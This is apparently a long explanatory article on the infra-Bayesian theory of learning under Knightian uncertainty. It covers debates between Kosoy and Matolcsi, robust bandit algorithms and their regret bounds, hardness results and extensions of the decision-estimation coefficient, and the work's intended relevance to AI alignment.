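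Kosoy looked for a stronger requirement and suggested that the learner should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the world. She withdrew the suggestion when she noticed that two true hypotheses, one more detailed than the other, may have no optimal policy in common. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, since it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit. Matolcsi seems right that this is a gap in the guarantee, though he didn't show that any reasonable algorithm would be affected by it.

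### How much the guarantees protect

Matolcsi called the general guarantees "pretty weak", but he found a case in which they clearly improve on the classical ones. By 2023 Kosoy had proved that some substantial classes of hypotheses are learnable, which the 2020 posts had not done. One such class consists of worlds with finitely many hidden states, where each action determines only a credal set for the next state and the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does.

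His case is a sequence of bits with a 1 at every position whose number has no square factor greater than 1 (such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10) and a 0 everywhere else. It extends his example of alternating observations to Bayesian agents whose hypotheses are ordinary worlds with finitely many states. The agent dislikes seeing a 1 and can take an action that hurts it and never helps. It can keep taking that action for as long as the sequence continues and still count as an excellent learner.

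An infra-Bayesian agent can have the hypothesis that every bit whose position is a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0, while the other bits may be anything. Murphy could then show a 1 at two thirds of the positions. The square-free sequence has a 1 at only 6/π² of them, or about 61%. If Murphy produced that sequence instead, bad observations would fall by 6 percentage points, but the agent would take the penalized action every time. Murphy gains overall if the penalty is more than about 6% of the loss from a bad observation. The flawed policy therefore has substantial regret under this hypothesis, so no policy that learns the class can have the flaw, even in a world that the agent can't fully describe. If the hypothesis also covered multiples of 25, the threshold would fall to about 3%.

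The protection depends on having a hypothesis that accounts for most of the good things that happen, and Matolcsi couldn't say how detailed the hypotheses would need to be. He considered adding one in which everything unrelated to the stove causes at most a certain average loss. The difficulty is choosing the period to average over. If it is a fixed number of steps, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will falsify every such hypothesis. If it is the agent's whole life, hypotheses must be able to refer to the length of that life, and the class may no longer be learnable. For example, one hypothesis might be that the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold, which the agent could test only by spending half its life getting burnt.

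Kosoy replied that it is natural to assume some prior is both rich enough and tractable. A simplicity prior over programs with limited running time almost works, and deep learning shows that simple algorithms can acquire abilities in many fields. She thinks that success very likely has a mathematical explanation, probably such a prior. Nobody had found one, so her reply is more a research plan than an answer.

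Matolcsi also weakened one of the theory's standard examples, in which a Bayesian is supposed to struggle to learn that every second bit of a sequence is fixed when the other bits follow no pattern. He points to a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which implies that Solomonoff induction can learn this. (Solomonoff induction is the idealised Bayesian method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours short programs.) The paper leaves open whether it can also do so when the regular bits only have a fixed probability of being 1.

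The best defence of the theory here is about computation. No program can run Solomonoff induction, so a universe simple enough to suit it couldn't contain an agent that uses it. A version with limited computing power would have to assume that the universe is both simple and easy to compute, which is false. An infra-Bayesian version needs to assume only that the universe has some simple properties that are easy to compute.

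Some other problems were outside the theory's scope. Matolcsi considered traps the most serious shortcoming of AIXI as a model of a real agent, because with some priors it never tries anything new and with others it soon kills itself. In 2023 Kosoy had only unexplored ideas for a separate theory of traps. Matolcsi also found only "the most preliminary results" about games between infra-Bayesian agents. *Infra-Bayesian Haggling* addressed such games in May 2024. It starts from the expectation that agents built to handle non-realizability should have strong guarantees in games, and the hope that they would cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts they won't.

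### What it adds to earlier robust methods

Kosoy told AXRP in 2022 that infra-Bayesianism took its concepts from imprecise probability theory, which had been used mostly by decision theorists and economists. She has never claimed that worst-case choice over sets of probabilities was new. Operations researchers have a closely related model, the *robust Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees the state of the world, and that state and the agent's action fix the probabilities for the next state. In a robust one, they fix only a set of probabilities, and the planner chooses the policy with the best worst case. The fourth part of Gelb's sequence deals with much the same structure.

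Others have reached similar mathematics by different routes. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses credal sets to describe how the source of a model's data may vary between training and use. It infers the sets from several training sets and derives bounds on the model's error, both with and without realizability, but it covers fitting models, not agents that act. Cole Wyeth, who worked on the grain-of-truth problem, titled an April 2025 LessWrong post *I "invented" semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*.

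The editor of the Alignment Newsletter took the resemblance into account in his summary of Filan's first interview. He saw the contribution as a formal decision procedure that uses Knightian uncertainty and still has many of the properties one would want, rather than as the idea of Knightian uncertainty itself. Two of those properties, the update rule and dependence on policies, go beyond the standard robust process.

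The update rule matters when Murphy's choice is hidden and affects more than one situation. In the standard robust process, Murphy chooses afresh at every step and the agent sees the state. Suppose that in the example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, he could likewise use either environment's payoffs after heads, regardless of what he would have done after tails. Saying "tails" after tails would then earn at least 0.5, and either answer after heads could earn 0. Always saying "tails" and always naming the side that came up would both be worth 0.25. The agent would be indifferent between its answers after heads, both before and after seeing the coin. Ordinary conditioning would be enough, without the constant b.

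In the original example, Murphy must pick one environment before the coin lands, and the agent can't see which. What he could have done to the agent after tails therefore limits what he can do after heads, and b tracks this. Gilboa and Schmeidler already had an equivalent rule, which the originators built into a theory of learning with many weighted hypotheses.

Dependence on policies is a larger departure. In a robust process, the set of probabilities depends on the state and the action. A belief function lets the set depend on everything the agent would do in other situations. Kosoy explained why this matters for learning when she replied to a sceptical commenter under Matolcsi's review. She said that a classical reinforcement learner that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly learns to take one box, but doesn't find the best policy for every game of this kind.

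In *counterfactual mugging*, another puzzle from decision theory, a predictor tosses a fair coin each round. After tails, it asks the agent for $1. After heads, it gives the agent $10 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Always paying earns an average of $4.50 a round, while always refusing earns nothing. A learner that credits each result to the action it has just taken finds only that paying costs $1, so it stops paying. According to Kosoy, an infra-Bayesian learner provably approaches the best possible reward in repeated problems of this type, as long as they are pseudocausal. She added that this specifies what a learner should achieve and isn't an algorithm. As of 2023, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the hypotheses that counterfactual mugging requires, though she expected that one exists.

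Matolcsi most liked how the theory handles problems like Newcomb's. He thought it was well equipped for them, and found infra-Bayesian physicalism more natural still, though he wasn't convinced that such problems are important. The commenter Kosoy was answering was less impressed. The Nirvana trick gives certain cases infinite reward only so that they won't count as the worst case, and the commenter asked why the theorist doesn't just cross them out by hand. To this commenter, the trick's failure in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes showed that its results contain only what the theorist had already assumed.

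Kosoy answered that newer versions of the theory don't need Nirvana, because a hypothesis can give no probability to a history that contradicts the prediction. She had also come to doubt that an agent should succeed when the boxes are clear and the prediction is perfect, because an agent that sees something impossible under its hypothesis has to discard the hypothesis, or it could never learn. "There is being updateless, and then there is being too updateless", she wrote. The commenter expected that a learning agent could still succeed in this case, but Kosoy suspected that this was provably impossible.

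She then corrected her claim about physicalism after her spouse pointed out a mistake. A physicalist agent would take one box in a simple repeated version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. But it might fail if it first had to press one of two buttons, and the predictor filled the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. The agent might not count the version of itself that pressed the other button as itself, so it might treat that version's choice as unpredictable.

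### From theorems to safe AI

Matolcsi explains the case for studying ideal agents with an example from chess. Nobody can predict how Garry Kasparov or the program AlphaZero will answer an opening by examining their neurons. But both approximate perfect play, so a proof that perfect play avoids a certain quick checkmate is a reason to expect that they will avoid it too. A theory of ideal agents might similarly help people predict powerful AI.

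Matolcsi doubts that the first dangerous AI systems will be close enough to any ideal for infra-Bayesianism to be useful in understanding them. He imagines them as about as capable as Napoleon and the weapons physicist Edward Teller combined, with the ability to copy themselves. Napoleon had goals, sometimes changed his mind in response to evidence, and prepared for bad outcomes as an infra-Bayesian would. But Matolcsi argues that knowing how infra-Bayesian choice differs from Bayesian choice wouldn't have helped a British general predict Napoleon's movements. He expects such AI to be a similar collection of rough methods. Kosoy hopes either to build AI on principles that people understand or to find out in what sense deep learning approximates an ideal. Matolcsi expects opaque training to produce dangerous AI before anyone can do the first, and he doubts that success with the second would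 make infra-Bayesianism relevant.

They also disagree about what to build. Kosoy's proposal would give great power to an AI that acts on its users' values. Matolcsi rejected it mainly because of the monotonicity principle, but he also distrusts any AI that maximises a fixed goal. If an AI discovers something strange about the universe with moral implications, he wants it to tell people and leave the decision to them. In their discussions, Kosoy sometimes answered his worries with arguments from physics, for example that the reachable universe is probably finite. She said that such arguments might be completely wrong, and that working out the mathematics is usually a better way to understand these questions than "lots of philosophical hand-waving".

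In a 2025 forum discussion, one commenter argued that any version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with language models would probably be a change to the models' later training that made them generalise more cautiously. In this view, few of the theorems would carry over, and results that assume a world without traps would have little relevance to a safe language-model agent. The commenter meant this as a guide to which parts of the theory deserve work.

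Kosoy doesn't think making language-model agents safer is a workable route to aligned AI. She first wants a theory of agents that is finished in the way information theory is, meaning that it exists and engineers can use it. She thought it more likely than not that more than fifteen years remained, and she thought no method was likely to reduce the danger much within two. She also declined to discuss rough practical versions of infra-Bayesianism in public because she considers the information hazardous. The commenter accepted this but replied that the conversation then couldn't make progress. Her caution hinders adoption, since many outsiders would most want to see practical versions.

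Favourable opinions tend to come from people who value the theory as a way of thinking. Each year LessWrong's users review and vote on older posts, which *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* describes as a way to take stock and reward writers. The 2020 introduction received two written reviews, one of them by Appel. The other reviewer, who admired the sequence without understanding it, found it a productive metaphor for how brains work, since a brain can't give a probability to everything but can notice a pattern in a small part of the world. The reviewer also noted that the theory still relies on physically impossible operations, such as considering every hypothesis and searching the whole world for the worst case.

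### What clearer writing would not have changed

Matolcsi had the training, the time and regular access to Kosoy, so the quality of the writing can't be why he recommended other work. Some of his reasons are weaker now than they were in 2023. Ogren's version of physicalism avoids the monotonicity principle, and the originators' later papers contain the kind of specific result that he found lacking. His doubt that real AI systems will resemble ideal agents doesn't depend on how the theory is explained or on further theorems. Anyone who shares that doubt, or who expects dangerous AI within a few years, has a reason to work on something else. The commenter who objected to the Nirvana trick also decided against studying the theory in depth, citing a difference in basic philosophical approach.

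Matolcsi's account of his own motives suggests another cause. He applied to work with Kosoy because he was a pure mathematician and her alignment proposal was the most mathematical. He had met others who chose it for the same reason, and he came to think it was a bad reason. People who choose a subject because it suits their skills may leave once they see how far it is from the problem that brought them to the field.

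The difficulty of the posts may even have helped attract people like him. When he first saw the ambitious problem statements followed by an "imposing wall of mathematical formulas", he assumed the mathematics solved most of the problems. A clearer account would have let him see much sooner how many were still open.

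## Robust bandits: from a 2024 preprint to an efficient algorithm in 2026

When Matolcsi complained in 2023 that the theory had many definitions and few results, its originators had published almost nothing that a learning theorist could check without first learning the theory's language. Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, changed that in May 2024. It proves how fast a learner's regret grows in some of the bandit problems promised in the 2020 introduction. A shorter version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

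### The game and its regret

The bird with three levers faced a simple *bandit problem*, a repeated choice among options that learning theorists call arms. In a *robust bandit*, which the thesis calls an imprecise bandit, each arm fixes only a credal set, and an adversary chooses from it. Kosoy and Pathak define the game as follows. The adversary first picks a true hypothesis h* from a class H. Every hypothesis in H assigns each arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. The learner knows H, the number of rounds T and the reward r(x, y) for each arm x and outcome y, but it doesn't know h*. Each round then has four steps:

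1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in the credal set h*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives r(x, y).

The best guarantee available to someone who knows h* is

$$V^*=\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)],$$

and the learner's regret is how far it falls short of earning that much in every round:

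$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

This is essentially the regret from the 2020 posts, applied to a repeated choice. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T for every hypothesis in the class, whatever the adversary does.

Suppose there are two arms, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner has two hypotheses. Each hypothesis sets a minimum average reward for each arm and allows every distribution that meets those minimums.

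| | Minimum on A | Minimum on B | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5, from A |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4, from B |

An optimistic learner acts on the hypothesis with the better guarantee until the evidence rules it out. Here it plays A until A's average falls detectably below 0.5, then switches to B for good. Suppose hypothesis 2 is true, but the adversary keeps paying 0.5 on A. The learner never finds out that hypothesis 1 is false, but it earns 0.5 a round, which is more than the benchmark of 0.4. To hurt the learner, the adversary has to pay less than 0.4 on A, which gives the learner evidence against hypothesis 1.

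The adversary can do only limited damage before the learner switches. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the learner might abandon hypothesis 1 once its average reward over n plays of A falls below 0.5 − √(9.2/n). If hypothesis 1 is true, the chance that bad luck ever makes the learner abandon it is at most about one in ten thousand. Until the switch, the learner's total reward is at least 0.5n − √(9.2n), and the benchmark is 0.4n. The learner's regret is therefore at most √(9.2n) − 0.1n, which peaks at 23 when n is 230. After the switch, B's average reward is at least the benchmark. The limit on regret is the same whether the adversary gives rewards of 0.3 from the start or gives high rewards for a thousand rounds and then stops.

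The benchmark is lower than the usual one for games against an adversary, which is the total reward the best single arm would have earned. If the adversary gives a reward of 0.5 on A but would have given 0.9 on B, the learner has no robust regret, although it falls 0.4 a round short of the usual benchmark. Kosoy describes this weaker notion of regret as a tradeoff for making weaker assumptions.

With finitely many arms, robust bandits add little, because algorithms can already meet the usual standard of nearly matching the best arm in hindsight. The arm with the best guarantee earns at least V* a round on average whatever happens, so the best arm in hindsight earns at least that much too. Any algorithm that nearly matches the best arm in hindsight therefore also has low robust regret. One such algorithm is Exp3, from 2002, whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the product of the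 number of arms and the number of rounds.

### Infinitely many arms

Exp3's guarantee becomes useless when there are infinitely many arms, for example when each arm is a dose or a duration. Algorithms for such cases must assume some regularity, usually that an arm's average reward is a linear function of its features. That function may be fixed, or an adversary may change it between rounds. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* requires only that the credal set vary regularly with the arm. Within that set, the adversary may respond to different arms in unrelated ways.

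Kosoy's example is a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day. Traffic depends on events around the city and on drivers' habits from earlier settings, so no setting has a fixed distribution of results. Drivers may also change their behaviour abruptly when a light's duration crosses some threshold, so results need not vary smoothly with the setting. In her simplified version, one road runs from a neighbourhood to the beach, another to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of trips on the crossing road and the average number of leisure trips are unknown constants, but the split between beach and cinema can change arbitrarily from day to day.

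A driver's chance of meeting a red light is the fraction of the time that it is red, and the average wait at a red light is half its duration. Suppose leisure drivers get 20 seconds of red and 40 of green at both junctions. They wait 3.3 seconds on average, and drivers on the crossing road wait 13.3 seconds at each junction. With six leisure trips for every trip on the crossing road, the total wait is 47 seconds per seven trips, however the leisure trips divide between the beach and the cinema. Changing the cinema junction to 30 seconds each way would reduce the total to 41 seconds if all leisure drivers went to the beach, but raise it to 66 if they all went to the cinema. When both junctions have the same timings, the unpredictable split doesn't affect the total, and some plan of this kind always has the lowest worst-case wait. The learner therefore needs only the two constant averages to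 choose the timings.

In this city, Kosoy's algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. She gets the same rate for a doctor who adjusts the doses of several drugs each month for a patient with three symptoms. The first symptom's probability depends on the doses in a known way, except for one constant that differs between patients. Nobody can predict the second symptom, so the doctor plans for the worst. The third symptom's probability depends on the doses, the other two symptoms and four more constants that differ between patients.

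The algorithm, IUCB, is based on UCB (*upper confidence bound*), a standard method for ordinary bandits. UCB scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries the arm more often, then plays the arm with the highest score. With rewards between −1 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bonus is about 0.61 after 100 tries and 0.12 after 2,500. An arm with a high score is either good or overrated, and playing an overrated arm produces evidence that lowers its score. IUCB extends this optimistic scoring to arms with credal sets.

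The algorithm's regret depends partly on geometry. A hypothesis confines the average outcome for each arm to a flat surface, such as a line or a plane, and the possible outcomes fill a bounded region. If the surface only grazes the region, a small error in locating it can greatly change the worst case. Suppose the region is a disc of radius 1 and the surface is a line. If the line is 0.6 from the centre, half its length inside the disc is 0.80, and moving it outwards by 0.01 shortens that half-length by 0.008. If the line is 0.98 from the centre, the same move shortens the half-length by 0.058, from 0.199 to 0.141. A constant S, between 0 and 1, measures how far the surfaces are from grazing the region. Every point of the surface outside the region must be at least S times as far from the region as it is from the part of the surface inside. For the disc, S equals the half-length.

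Kosoy also proves lower bounds, in special cases, on how regret scales with the number of unknown parameters, with S, and with a second geometric quantity, R. If there is a clear gap between the best option and the rest, regret can grow with the logarithm of T instead of its square root. Her framework thereby gives a new result about repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs, which outsiders had already studied. Brendan O'Donoghue, Tor Lattimore and Ian Osband had reported that an optimistic algorithm often did better than Exp3 in practice in these games, although Exp3 had the better proven bound. Kosoy shows that her own optimistic algorithm has logarithmic regret in such games when there is a gap. She doesn't prove the same for theirs, so their observation remains only partly explained.

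The thesis treats robust bandits as a statistical problem and measures learning by the reward lost along the way. Kosoy regarded the problem as a test of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs an impossible amount of data, and in this setting it did not. The thesis did not address how much computation is needed. She suspected that nobody had an efficient algorithm mainly because nobody had got round to finding one. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* improved her bounds in 2025 as part of a more general theory but did not address computation either.

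### A learner that runs in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient algorithm for a substantial class of robust bandits with infinitely many arms. They call a learner efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the number of rounds, T, and the size of the problem's description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in that size times T to some power below 1. Without the condition on regret, any slow learner could qualify by postponing its long calculations until its running time was small compared with the number of rounds.

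In their *linear robust bandits*, the arms fill a ball in one space and the outcomes fill a ball in another. (A ball in two dimensions is a disc, and in one dimension an interval.) The reward is a linear function of the arm and the outcome. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations

$$C\,\bar y+B\,x+d=0$$

that the average outcome ȳ must satisfy for arm x. The learner doesn't know the matrices C and B or the vector d. For example, let the arm be a number between −1 and 1, let the outcome be a point in a disc of radius 1, and let the reward be the point's height. One possible hypothesis is that the point's horizontal position averages half the arm. The adversary controls the height, so the guarantee is −√(1 − x²/4). This is −1 at x = 0 and about −0.87 at either end, where the disc leaves the adversary the least room.

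The learner combines each arm and average outcome into one longer vector, (1, x, ȳ). The true hypothesis confines these vectors to a flat subspace through the origin. Without noise, the learner could record each new direction it observed, but noise makes every direction uncertain, so it instead keeps an ellipsoid that grows with evidence. The ellipsoid represents the average outcomes that the learner currently considers possible. Because it starts small, the worst case within it is too favourable at first, which makes the learner optimistic. The learner never needs to learn directions that the adversary doesn't use, just as the learner with two arms never needed to discover that A could yield 0.1.

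Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simpler version that plays in blocks of n rounds. In each block, the learner plays the arm with the best worst case according to the ellipsoid. (If the ellipsoid allows no outcome at all for some arm, it plays that arm to learn about it.) At the end of the block, it averages the outcomes and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average lies outside. Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of n. Each of those blocks may lose an amount proportional to n. In the other blocks, the average agrees with the learner's optimistic estimate, up to an error of about 1/√n a round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret is therefore

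$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3) and then grows at the same rate.

This version wastes time because it finishes a block even when the first few outcomes are plainly inconsistent with the ellipsoid. The improved learner considers every possible outcome, but adds a penalty to those that fit its knowledge badly. If V is the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, it scores an arm by

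$$\min_y\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,p_V(x,y)\big],$$

where λ is about √T and p_V measures how far the outcome lies from what the learner has seen. It plays the arm with the highest score until the number of rounds in the block, multiplied by p_V for the average outcome, reaches 1. A surprise of 0.5 ends the block after two rounds, whereas one of 0.001 takes a thousand. A block of n rounds then loses about λ + n/λ at most, and the number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of T. With λ at √T, the total regret is of order √T, again apart from logarithms. No learner can achieve a better rate, because linear robust bandits include ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is a known lower bound.

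The remaining difficulty is finding the arm with the highest score, where an arm's score is a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to rewrite that minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation. This problem still isn't convex, and non-convex problems can be very hard to solve. But it has only six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. An algorithm that Daniel Bienstock published in 2016 solves problems with a fixed number of such constraints to any required accuracy in polynomial time.

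The theorem bounds how fast the learner's loss can grow, but its constants are large. With two-dimensional arms and outcomes, a reward equal to one coordinate of the outcome, and the most favourable value of S, the bound is smaller than the maximum possible loss only after about 200 billion rounds. Algorithms usually perform far better than proofs of this kind guarantee, but the paper reports no experiments testing this one.

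Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves. They disclose that GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, then improved it to √T, and that AI models drafted the appendix proofs, which they revised over several rounds. The group has had only two or three researchers for most of its existence, so AI help could matter more to it than another introduction for newcomers.

### Where the problem becomes intractable

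Small changes to this setting make it *NP-hard*, meaning that an efficient learner would also provide efficient algorithms for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The proofs use two of these problems, MAX-CUT and CLIQUE. MAX-CUT is the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. CLIQUE is the problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. A *simplex* is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent shape in another dimension.

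| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Yes, using Exp3 |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | No, by MAX-CUT |
| Polytope, such as a cube | Ball | Linear | No, by MAX-CUT |
| Ball | Ball | The outcome's coefficients depend on the arm | No, by CLIQUE |

Most of the proofs concern *planning*, or finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is already known. Kosoy and Pathak first show that any efficient learning algorithm can be used to plan efficiently, so if planning is hard, learning must be too. The planner runs the learning algorithm in a simulated game where the adversary always chooses a nearly worst outcome. If the algorithm has low regret, most of the arms it plays must be nearly optimal, so an arm from a random round probably is too.

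Planning can be hard even with linear equations because the guarantee is a convex function of the arm. Its graph curves upwards like a bowl, so the highest point lies on the edge of the set of arms. A simplex in n dimensions has only n + 1 corners, and Exp3 can treat each as a separate arm, but a cube has 2ⁿ corners.

The proof for cubes follows the disc example. Each point of a network corresponds to one coordinate of the arm, which lies between −1 and 1. For every link, the hypothesis makes one coordinate of the average outcome proportional to the difference between the values at the link's two ends. The adversary is most constrained when the sum of the squares of these differences is largest. A corner of the cube divides the points into two groups, those with value −1 and those with value 1, and each link between the groups adds 4 to the sum. In a triangle, any division leaves at least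 one link inside a group, so the largest sum is 8. In general, the best corner is a solution to MAX-CUT. When the outcomes form a simplex instead, the guarantee becomes a sum of absolute values, and finding its maximum means choosing a sign for each point of the network.

The problem in the last row of the table is hard for a different reason. If the arm can change the outcome's coefficients, a chain of equations can make parts of the average outcome proportional to the arm's coordinates, then to products of two of them, then to products of three. The reward can therefore be a cubic polynomial whose maximum can be used to find the size of the largest clique in a graph. Knightian uncertainty doesn't cause this difficulty, because every hypothesis in the construction leaves only one possible average outcome for each arm, so the adversary can't influence the average reward. These equations also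 belong to the class that Kosoy studied in 2024. Her suspicion proved right for part of that class, but no efficient learner can handle all of it unless the famous puzzles have efficient algorithms.

Easy planning doesn't ensure easy learning either. In another construction, both the arms and the hypotheses are sets of k points, and every outcome displays a network. A hypothesis guarantees only that the points in its set are all linked to one another. The reward is the fraction of pairs in the learner's set that are linked, so a learner that knows the hypothesis can play the same set and earn 1. But the adversary can display the same network in every round. If that network contains a clique of size k, meaning k points that are all linked, a learner that doesn't know the hypothesis has to find one itself. Until it does, it loses at least 1/190 per round when k is 20, since 20 points form 190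 pairs. Kosoy and Pathak leave open which other classes have efficient learners, and whether access to some natural set of subroutines would guarantee one.

### Why running time matters for alignment

In a LessWrong post of November 2026, Pathak explained how a theorem about bandits relates to superintelligent AI. He argues that unless people stop developing such systems, they must either make the present methods safe or invent new ones with safety built in. Either way, the resulting systems will be very good at learning, because nobody can fully specify the universe they will act in or the goals people want them to pursue. Physicists don't know all the laws of the universe, and people can't state their goals precisely. Similarly, people can recognize a cat in a picture without being able to write a program that does the same.

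He concludes that alignment requires learning algorithms with proven limits on the data and computation they need, and that these limits must hold when the agent is part of the world it is learning about. He uses robustness to meet the second requirement. He starts with bandits because they are among the simplest learning problems in which the learner interacts with its environment.

Requiring efficient computation fits the theory's original motivation, since an infra-Bayesian learner that needed unlimited computing power would be no easier to build than a Bayesian with an exact model of the world. But a linear bandit problem is much simpler than acting in the real world. The true hypothesis stays the same from round to round, no action can permanently ruin the learner's prospects, and the learner knows its reward function from the start, whereas Pathak's argument starts from goals that nobody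 can write down. Kosoy considers it an open question whether algorithms for linear models, or their direct descendants, will be part of a finished theory of learning.

### From "imprecise" to "robust"

The word "imprecise" in the thesis comes from the field that Peter Walley's 1991 book helped to found. The journal version kept the word and added the subtitle *Representing irreducible uncertainty as a zero-sum game*. In the same year, Appel and Kosoy switched to "robust". Kosoy and Pathak mention the change without giving a reason. The most likely reason is that "robust" was already familiar from robust Markov decision processes.

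The theory's name has nearly vanished from the papers. None of the four papers since 2024 has "infra-Bayesian" in its title. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* doesn't use the word in its abstract or background chapter, where it introduces credal sets through Ellsberg's experiments and the literature on imprecise probability. Kosoy and Pathak don't use the word at all, and their 81 references include none of the 2020 posts. They cite Kosoy's 2018 and 2023 forum posts on her wider agenda instead.

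On the forum, the originators at first still used the name "infra-Bayesian". Kosoy's list of posts shows that the April 2025 announcement of *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* was titled *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*. Kosoy treats "robust" and "infra-Bayesian" as names for the same setting, so the choice seems to have depended on the audience. But by November 2026 the older name was disappearing from the forum too. Pathak presents the work there as a way to handle agents that are part of their environment, refers readers to the agenda posts for background, and doesn't use the *Infra-Bayesianism* tag.

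With the new vocabulary, learning theorists avoid most of the obstacles that readers of the 2020 posts described. But it also means that someone who gave up on infra-Bayesianism in 2020 could easily miss that a short and fairly accessible part of it now exists under another name, and a researcher who builds on robust bandits might never come across the word "infra-Bayesianism".

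## General decision problems and ambiguous predictions, 2025 and 2026

Linear robust bandits are a narrow class of problems, and an algorithm for them doesn't show which other partial descriptions of the world an agent could learn from. Two papers at the Conference on Learning Theory address this broader question. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) covers agents that act to earn a reward, and *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) covers learners that only make predictions.

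### The price of finding out

Appel and Kosoy extended an existing theory of decision problems, in which each hypothesis gives a single distribution for each action. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) had introduced the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much reward an agent must give up to find out which of its hypotheses is true.

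Suppose an agent can pull lever A, which pays $1 half the time, or lever B. It believes B pays $1 on 30% of pulls, but under another hypothesis B pays on 70%. If the agent always pulls A, it never finds out which hypothesis is right, and it loses an average of 20 cents a round if B is the better lever. If it sometimes pulls B to check, each check costs 20 cents on average when its belief is correct.

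One version of the coefficient, from Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(H,\bar M)=\min_{p}\,\max_{M\in H}\Big\{V_M-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[f^M(a)]\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\bar M(a),M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

Here p gives the probability of each action, and M̄ is the agent's current belief. Under hypothesis M, f^M(a) is the average reward of action a, and V_M is the highest average reward of any action. D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The condition after the colon selects the hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from the current belief when the agent acts according to p. The agent chooses p to keep its loss small under all of these hypotheses.

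With ε² at 0.01, pulling B on 12% of rounds is enough to separate the two hypotheses, at a cost of 2.4 cents a round. In a longer game the agent can use a smaller ε, because slight differences add up over many rounds. With ε² at 0.0001, it needs to pull B on only 0.12% of rounds. If there are a thousand levers like B and at most one is good, the agent can't pull each of them on 12% of rounds, so with ε² at 0.01 the coefficient is the full 20 cents.

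According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the coefficient limits how well any algorithm can do, and an algorithm can use it to decide how much to explore. That algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, computes an estimate M̄ from past outcomes in each round, then draws an action from the distribution p that attains the minimum. Foster and colleagues proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds on regret, but they assumed that the true model is among the hypotheses.

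### When each hypothesis is a credal set

Appel and Kosoy weaken that assumption by letting each hypothesis assign a credal set to every action, as in a robust bandit. One of their examples is a self-driving car. Physical laws and common habits partly determine how surrounding traffic moves, but individual drivers are unpredictable, and new objects can come into sensor range at any time.

Appel and Kosoy had to change the coefficient in three ways. First, they made the distance asymmetric. The hypothesis that B pays at least 30% of the time can account for everything an agent would see if B paid exactly 50%, but the reverse isn't true. A belief therefore has zero distance from a hypothesis if it fits inside the hypothesis's credal set. Second, they redefined the loss as the gap between what a hypothesis guarantees and what the agent expects to earn under its current belief, since the adversary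 may be paying more than the worst case. Third, they made the cutoff gradual, so that a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance counts for half instead of not at all. With the strict cutoff, they couldn't bound the regret under hypotheses beyond it.

Forming beliefs is also harder. Suppose the true hypothesis is that a lever pays at least 0.7 on average. The lever pays 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. Its prediction is always in the credal set, so it counts as perfectly accurate, but it overstates the reward every time. With ordinary hypotheses, an accurate prediction can't be this optimistic.

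Appel and Kosoy solve this with a prediction market, much like the one in Kosoy's 2017 work on incomplete models. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts fall outside that hypothesis's credal set. Another bettor, the pessimist, makes money if the forecasts predict more reward than the agent receives. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can own more than this total, which limits both kinds of error.

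With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the squared distances between the forecasts and the true credal sets add up to at most about 12, however long the game lasts. Over 10,000 rounds, the forecasts overstate the total reward by at most about 470. In 2017 Kosoy had proved only that a suitable forecaster exists. The new forecaster has explicit error bounds, and a computer can run it if there are finitely many hypotheses and outcomes.

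### Bounds that don't meet

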